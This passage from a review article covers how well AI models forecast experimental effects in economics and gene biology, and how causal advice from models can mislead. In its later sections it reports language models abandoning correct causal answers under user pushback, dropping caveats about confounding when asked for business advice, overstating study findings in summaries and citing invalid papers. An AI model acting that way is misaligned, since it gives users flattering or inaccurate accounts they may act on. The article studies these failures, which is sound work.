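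Li and Ji suspect that something similar distorted their simulations. Real participants bring experience that the text of an intervention doesn't contain. If a model fills in that experience differently for people who read the intervention and people who don't, the difference between their answers is no longer the intervention's effect.

### Tests of current models

Most of these studies used models that were old or small by the standards of late 2026. Two studies from November 2026 tested newer models and got very different results, perhaps because one used the model to simulate participants and the other asked it for the effect directly.

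*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares Chiron, a model adapted to human behaviour, with simulations by three leading models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It measures effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Chiron's average error was 0.22, Qwen's was 0.80, and the leading models' errors were between 1.25 and 3.90.

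The leading models probably did badly partly because their simulated people were too alike, so a more capable model can be worse at simulating a population. In one comparison, none of the three produced any variation within the groups. Suppose real answers average 50 in one group and 54 in the other, with a standard deviation of 20, so that d is 0.2. If a model gets both averages right but its answers have a standard deviation of only 2, its d is 2.

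The models had much less trouble with the direction of the effects. Chiron got it right in 90.5% of cases and the other models in 79% to 83%. Those percentages match 38 correct out of 42 for Chiron and 33 to 35 for the others, so Chiron's lead in direction may depend on just a few effects. Its lead in predicting the size of the effects is much clearer.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to forecast effects directly instead of simulating participants. She gave them the plans economists had registered before running their studies, almost all of them randomized trials, and asked for the size of each effect and a range. Each model forecast only results that first appeared after its training cutoff, and none could search the web. The table gives the mean squared error on papers released since May 2026, in squared standard deviations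 of the outcome. The right-hand column removes the part of the error due to chance errors in the studies themselves, where those are known.

| Forecast | Error | Error without the studies' chance errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
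| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

All five models clearly beat both simple rules. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If monthly earnings had a standard deviation of $1,000, that would be an error of $53. The predicted effect sizes were also much more accurate than in GPT-4's simulations. When one of Astra's forecasts was 10 points higher than another, the real effect was on average 8.6 points higher, so the model exaggerated differences between effects only slightly. Results fell within the models' 80% ranges about 80% of the time, and effects with wider ranges were harder to predict.

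Individual forecasts can still be far off. Taking square roots in the right-hand column gives a typical error of 0.12 for Astra, compared with a typical effect of 0.20. A few papers account for much of that error, so a user would usually see a smaller error than this and occasionally a much larger one.

This is the best evidence so far that language models can forecast the effects of new experiments on people. It supports forecasts about economics trials that have a detailed plan, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer. It gives less support to forecasts about a policy unlike anything economists have tested. The 862 questions for Astra came from only 21 papers, and effects within a paper are often related, so the effective sample is smaller than 862. Vivalt also had to drop most of the questions she started with, usually because the finished paper reported no matching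 result.

Asking a model for the effect directly may work better than simulating participants, for two reasons. The model can use its knowledge that most interventions have small effects, which no simulated participant would take into account. It also reads the full design, as Gui and Toubia recommend. But Vivalt's experiments differed from those used to test Chiron, so the contrast between the two studies could have other causes.

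Models may recall results from before their training cutoff, so it is important to test them only on later ones. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports on models that forecast whether cancer trials would finish or stop early. The score is the chance of correctly telling a trial that stopped early from one that finished, so guessing gives 0.5. On trials resolved after GPT-5.5's cutoff, its score fell from 0.84 to 0.65, Claude's from 0.90 to 0.72 and Gemini's from 0.83 to 0.59. Recall may not explain the whole fall, because later trials may also be harder to predict. These forecasts are about whether a trial finishes, not the effect of its treatment, but a model could recall either from the same reports.

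### Forecasting what a gene does

Biologists can now raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and measure how thousands of other genes respond in single cells. They can't test every gene in every kind of cell, let alone every pair of genes, so a model that predicts the results would be useful. Several groups have trained foundation models, large networks similar to language models, on atlases that record gene activity in millions of cells. Most of these data are observational, since nobody altered the cells' genes.

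*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep networks, GEARS and CPA. The first test used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

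The researchers compared the seven networks with a rule that adds the effects of the two genes. If one gene raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and the other raises it by 2, the rule predicts that the pair will raise it by 3. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule, which uses no data on pairs.

The networks were no better than a forecast of no change at identifying interactions, where a pair's joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. About 4% of the measured responses were interactions. The rule can't forecast them, so finding them could have been a reason to use a network. In most interactions, the joint effect is smaller than the sum. A forecast of no change is also smaller than the sum, so it correctly flags many of these cases.

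In the second test, the models forecast the effect of lowering the activity of a gene that no experiment in their training data had altered. CPA and scFoundation couldn't be used for this test. None of the other models was consistently more accurate than simply predicting the average result of the training experiments for every gene.

### What the training data add

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also examined whether the networks had learned anything useful that their forecasts failed to exploit. They used a simple linear model:

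Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y contains the measured activity of every gene in every experiment, and b contains each gene's average activity. G describes each measured gene with a few numbers, and P does the same for each altered gene. The model learns W, which links G and P. The researchers could take G or P from any source and see whether the forecasts improved.

Using gene embeddings (G) from scGPT or scFoundation gave better predictions than the overall average, but not consistently better ones than computing G from the training experiments. Pretraining on cell atlases added little. Computing perturbation embeddings (P) from a large set of experiments that reduced gene expression in another cell line consistently gave better predictions than every other method.

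This fits the view that causal claims need causal assumptions or experiments. The atlases show which genes are active together, while the second source shows what happens when someone alters a gene. However, the second source included experiments on the same genes the model was tested on, so the model was applying known results from one kind of cell to another. It did better for genes that behave similarly in both. Its success doesn't show that a model can predict the effect of altering a gene that no one has altered before.

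### Comparisons from 2026

Later comparisons are somewhat more favourable to deep networks. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. One deep network, PerturbNet, was the best at identifying which genes an intervention had changed, both for genes new to the model and for new combinations. This may matter more than the average error to a biologist looking for genes to study further. But no method reliably forecast how a new type of cell would respond to a known treatment.

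The fine-tuned foundation models made forecasts that were too similar to one another, and they underestimated the joint effect of combinations when it exceeded the sum of the individual effects. GPT-4's simulations of people had the opposite problem and overestimated effects.

The choice of measure affects these results as much as it did in the tests on people. For most datasets in the 2026 comparison, forecasts of gene activity after an intervention had correlations above 0.95 with the measurements, and these correlations were highest for interventions with the smallest effects. Suppose an intervention changes 20 of 1,000 genes by 1 unit, and activity normally varies between genes with a standard deviation of 2 units. A forecast of no change would then have a correlation above 0.99. When Li and colleagues instead scored the forecast changes in activity, interventions with large effects were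 easier to predict.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, looked at treatments such as interferon, an immune signal, whose effects are known in some types of cell but not in the one of interest. Their forecast for the average activity of each gene is

activity in untreated cells of the new type + s × average change in the other types

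The average gives more weight to types that resemble the new one. The number s is how strongly the new type should respond. For interferon, the researchers estimate s from how active the relevant genes are before treatment. A further step adjusts the spread between cells.

In each of four datasets, this calculation matched or beat scGen, a standard deep network for the task, on at least eight of nine measures. Across the four datasets combined, it also beat two newer networks on all nine measures and a third on seven. In the interferon data, most of scGen's advantage over a plain average had come from getting the strength of the response right. The calculation needs no training beyond simple line fitting, so a biologist with results for several cell types can easily check whether a network predicts better.

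*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent studies and also concludes that existing foundation models often don't outperform simpler methods. It isn't fully independent evidence, because its first author also led the 2025 comparison.

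## Harm from causal advice that the model cannot support

A wrong forecast about a gene may lead a biologist to waste one experiment. Mistakes can do much more harm when a hospital or company acts on a model's output without running an experiment. People can read a risk score, a list of important features or a summary of a study as a recommendation to act, even if nobody built the system to predict the action's effects. Researchers have observed such misleading outputs or derived them mathematically, but none of the studies in this section measured harm to people who followed a model's advice, so the harm is inferred from the models' errors.

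### Risk scores that decide treatment

In the 1990s, researchers trying to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home considered testing neural networks in a clinical trial. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why they decided against it, even though the networks were the most accurate of the methods they compared. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, with ties counting as half.

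A less accurate system that learned readable rules revealed the asthma problem. One rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying, because the intensive care they received had lowered their death rate in the records. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could find it by inspecting them.

The records showed the risk of death under the usual care, but the decision depended on the risk at home. Suppose 8% of patients with asthma and 11% of other patients die under the usual care, but 25% and 13% would die at home. A model that accurately predicts risk under the usual care would rank the patients with asthma as safer to send home. Sending 100 of them home would cause 17 extra deaths, compared with 2 for 100 other patients.

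The researchers knew how to correct the asthma problem, for example by retraining the networks without those patients. They still rejected the networks, because the networks could have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for instance if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that they could change. Nobody used the networks to decide patients' care, so the number of patients they would have harmed is unknown.

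Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It found the asthma pattern again and predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. They noticed the patterns because the results were medically surprising. A confounded pattern that agreed with what doctors already believed would be much harder to notice.

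### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prognosis can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though it works better on fast-growing tumours.

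The paper gives no figures for this example, so suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for the others. The hospital used to treat everyone but now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival before the model | Survival after |
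|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual rates, would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived. But the hospital might respond by retraining the model on the new records. The new model would correctly predict 20% and still have an AUC of 0.71, and the hospital would go on using it to withhold radiotherapy from the patients who benefit from the treatment.

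A model's AUC can also fall because the model helped patients. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks but lowers the AUC from 0.66 to 0.56. Someone who judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases arise under a wide range of conditions, and their simulations produced them with ordinary treatment effects. The proofs cover a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no trait and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't document a hospital where this happened. But doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, and this practice could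 lead to such cases.

### Important features as things to change

Many systems explain a prediction by listing the features that contributed most to it. It is tempting to read such a list as advice, so that if high blood pressure adds to a patient's predicted risk, lowering it should reduce the risk. The newer pneumonia model makes it easy to see why this doesn't follow. It calculates

log-odds of death = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

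Each fⱼ is one feature's contribution, and each fᵢⱼ is an extra contribution from a pair of features. These terms determine exactly how the prediction will change if someone edits xⱼ in the patient's record, but not how the patient's risk will change if a doctor alters what xⱼ measures.

In this model, for example, a patient who has not had a blood test for urea nitrogen has a lower predicted risk. Doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy, so its absence is a good sign, but cancelling the test would not lower a patient's actual risk.

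Better explanation methods can't solve this problem, because the graphs of these contributions already describe the model accurately. In the kidney-stone records, a model that uses only the treatment would give open surgery a contribution of about −5 percentage points, while a model that also uses stone size would give it +4 to +6 points. Each figure is correct for its model, and choosing between them requires knowing that stone size is a confounder.

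*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool that lets experts edit such models. In its pneumonia example, the predicted risk of death jumps between ages 86 and 87. The tool can smooth out the jump, but the paper notes that finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments and analysis. The example also sets asthma's contribution to zero, which the paper calls conservative because asthma may well increase the risk. The causal knowledge behind such edits comes from the experts, not from the graphs.

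Specialists in explaining models also use causal language loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 185 claims from interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. In 53.5% of them, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. For example, researchers wrote that a network "encodes" something when they had shown only that they could predict it from the network's activity. These claims are about the insides of models, and the loose wording doesn't mean that the underlying results were wrong. But if specialists write this way, a manager is unlikely to be more careful when reading a chart of "key drivers".

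### Associations rewritten as effects

Language models can introduce a causal claim just by rewording a study's findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. In one abstract, each healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes among women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

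The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, after a simple request and after an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
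|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Most of the models wrote less faithful summaries when they were asked for accuracy. The Claude models stayed closest to the original texts. For a set of 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries that experts wrote for a medical journal's readers.

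These figures overstate how often the models made causal errors. The study counts a summary as broad if it changes "did not result in" to "does not increase", which is often harmless, and it does not separately count summaries that turned associations into effects. But some of the other changes matter too. A trial had found that the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, without mentioning the doses or the period. A doctor who relied on that summary might prescribe the drug for longer than the trial had tested it. Peters and Chin-Yee did not study whether doctors do this.

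Other tests measure illusions of causality, which are beliefs in a causal link that the evidence doesn't support. Carro (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, had three models write news headlines about correlations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely to present a correlation as causal. The models made this mistake more often, especially GPT-4o-Mini, when the prompt included a user's belief that the link was causal. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) used a task from psychology in which the subject judges from a set of cases whether a treatment causes recovery. All three models it tested inferred causal links that the cases didn't support.

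### Requests for a recommendation

Newer models can explain a great deal about confounding but often leave it out of their advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models from the first half of 2026 on six short business scenarios. In one scenario, firms that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, though such firms may also differ in size and industry. One prompt asked the model to examine the data academically, from the perspective of causal relationships, and another asked for management advice. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

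| Model | Academic prompt | Advice prompt | Advice, after a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The follow-up only asked the model to reconsider its judgment in terms of causal relationships. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, where the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five, where the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, one reply in 200 was cautious.

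The academic prompt and the follow-up both mentioned causal relationships, so the contrast may depend more on whether the user raised the subject than on whether the setting was academic or business. Either way, a manager who doesn't think to ask about causation is unlikely to hear about it. The study is also small, with only six scenarios, all about AI adoption. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the replies, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the grades and agreed with 90% of them.

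Models may also give up a correct causal judgment when a user pushes back. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested mostly older models on short stories that contain a causal trap, such as Simpson's paradox. Under social pressure, the models abandoned 30.1% of their correct answers, compared with 2.1% in a test on school mathematics. The comparison is rough, because the pressure took different forms and the models were much less accurate on the causal questions to begin with. Changing an answer is more reasonable when confidence in it is low. But users who ask for causal advice often have a preferred answer, so this weakness is likely to matter in practice.

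### Tuning on past business results

Companies fine-tune language models to write text that gets results, such as more clicks or bookings. The best training data come from experiments, but most companies have far more records of what they published and how it performed. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) describes how training on these records can go wrong. Suppose rental listings with the word "affordable" in the title get more bookings because the properties are cheap. A model trained on these listings might learn to use the word and put it in the title of a luxury villa.

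That example is hypothetical, but Loghmani produced a similar error with real data from a question-and-answer website. Answers posted on Mondays got higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer. The phrase could not have affected the scores, because users had already given them.

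The original model used the word "Happy" in 1.1% of its answers. After training to imitate the answers in the data, it used the word in 13.7%, or about one in seven, the same as the share of Monday answers in the data. After training to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers, the figure rose to 21.2%, because the preference training had rewarded the word for being associated with busy days.

Past records are still useful. Loghmani also used headlines from the website Upworthy, which had tested alternatives in randomized experiments. A model trained on the experiments predicted the better of two new headlines with an AUC of 0.82. A second model, trained on one headline from each experiment and its click rate, reached 0.74. It had only about a quarter as many headlines to learn from, so confounding may explain only part of the difference.

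Testing on held-out records did not reveal the confounding. Click rates varied from month to month, and the held-out records followed the same pattern, so a model that learned the pattern looked accurate. Loghmani predicted the experimental results better by constraining the model more heavily than was best for predicting the held-out records.

He also proposes estimating how much a recorded confounder contributed to each outcome and subtracting that amount before tuning. In a simulation, positive headlines and popular teams both attracted more readers, but stories about popular teams tended to be sad. Tuning on the raw results raised the model's headline positivity score only from 0.45 to 0.49, while tuning on the corrected results raised it to 0.85. The correction can remove only the effects of recorded confounders, and the simulation had no unrecorded ones.

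The workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* also mentions messages meant to get patients to take their medicine, where a mistake could do more harm than a bad headline. If clinics had sent firm reminders mainly to patients who were missing doses, the records would link firm reminders with missed doses even if the reminders helped. A model tuned on those records would learn to avoid firm reminders.

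### Stating the evidence and its limits

One remedy is to have the model state what kind of evidence supports each claim. For example, it could write "women with healthier habits had less diabetes in an observational study" instead of "healthy habits lower the risk", so readers can see that the link may not be causal. Naming the population and the main assumption would also help, as the dulaglutide summary shows.

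Models can also get the evidence wrong. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on judging medical hypotheses and citing papers in support. Their accuracy ranged from 53% to 82%, and they were better at recognizing true hypotheses than at rejecting false ones. Only 11% to 58% of the papers they cited were valid, depending on the model. A model's statement that "a randomized trial found this" is therefore weak evidence until someone has found the trial. It is safer to give the model the source document and check the model's wording against it.

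Asking for accuracy made most summaries broader, so general instructions to be careful are unreliable. Okumura's follow-up worked much better, perhaps because it named the issue. But the right response in all six scenarios was to express doubt, so a model that doubted everything would also have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether the follow-up helps models tell good evidence from bad.

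Chang and Geng's results suggest that having a second model criticize causal answers might not make them more accurate. In their strictest procedure, the second model criticized each answer, named the type of trap and made the first model draw a causal graph before answering again. The models abandoned 21% to 32% of their correct answers and failed to correct about half of the errors the critic had detected. Overall accuracy changed by between −2 and +10 percentage points, depending on the model. Criticism of this kind can help, but a developer would have to test it on the model in question.

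### Declining to answer

A model can also refuse to endorse a causal claim. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 5,147 test cases, counts a refusal as good only if the model identifies what threatens the conclusion, asks for the missing information that would settle the matter, and withholds its endorsement until it has that information. Replying only that "more research is needed" is not enough. For the firms with lower labour costs, a good reply would point out that large firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and ask how costs changed at similar firms that didn't adopt it.

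The test also includes valid claims, such as conclusions from randomized trials and natural experiments, and counts rejecting them as an error. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Geng and colleagues found that an overall accuracy score hides failures such as excessive scepticism.

A model that declines to make a causal claim can still help by recommending an experiment whose result it doesn't know. The manager in Okumura's scenario, for example, could introduce AI in half of the company's teams, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' costs after six months.

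### Trials before and after deployment

The most reliable remedy is to test the effect of using the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which randomly chosen doctors see the model's predictions and the others don't. Comparing their patients' outcomes shows whether the model helps, however accurate its predictions are. In the radiotherapy example, survival would be 40% among patients whose doctors used the model and 50% among the rest.

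Such a trial would need nearly 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if patients with the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Comparing patients before and after the hospital introduced the model would be cheaper, but other changes in care over the same period could hide the harm or be mistaken for it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also note that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance. Their example shows why this is not enough, so hospitals should also track which patients get which treatments and how they fare. After deployment, a hospital could even withhold the predictions from a small random group of doctors to notice if the model stopped helping.

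A trial can also test a model that estimates the benefit of radiotherapy for each type of tumour, instead of the patient's chance of survival. If the hospital had used such a model, it would have kept treating fast-growing tumours and stopped treating slow-growing ones, halving the number of treatments without any additional deaths. But estimating that benefit requires causal assumptions or an experiment.

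### The cost of withholding uncertain advice

Rejecting a model out of caution can also harm patients. The pneumonia researchers gave up the more accurate networks to avoid unknown dangers, but logistic regression would have misjudged the risk of some patients whom the networks ranked correctly. A patient whose risk is underestimated may miss needed hospital care. Overestimating risk can also do harm, because hospitals are dangerous for patients with weak immune systems, and Caruana and colleagues note that low-risk patients are safer at home. Rejecting the networks was still reasonable, but nobody measured whether it saved lives overall.

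People often have to decide before good evidence exists, and if a model gives them no answer, they may have to rely on a worse source of advice. Suppose that, on the available evidence, a treatment has a 70% chance of raising the recovery rate by 10 percentage points and a 30% chance of lowering it by 10. Using it raises recovery by 4 points on average. If 1,000 patients a year need treatment and doctors wait two years for a trial before using it, 80 fewer patients recover on average. Once the trial has settled whether the treatment works, doctors will use it only if it does. This increases the average gain from 4 points to 7, or 30 more recoveries a year, so it would take almost three years after the trial to make up for the delay.

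Waiting for the trial is therefore worthwhile when doctors will use the treatment for decades and wouldn't run the trial once the treatment was in general use. For a patient who must choose today, the most useful answer is the 70% estimate together with the reasons it might be wrong.
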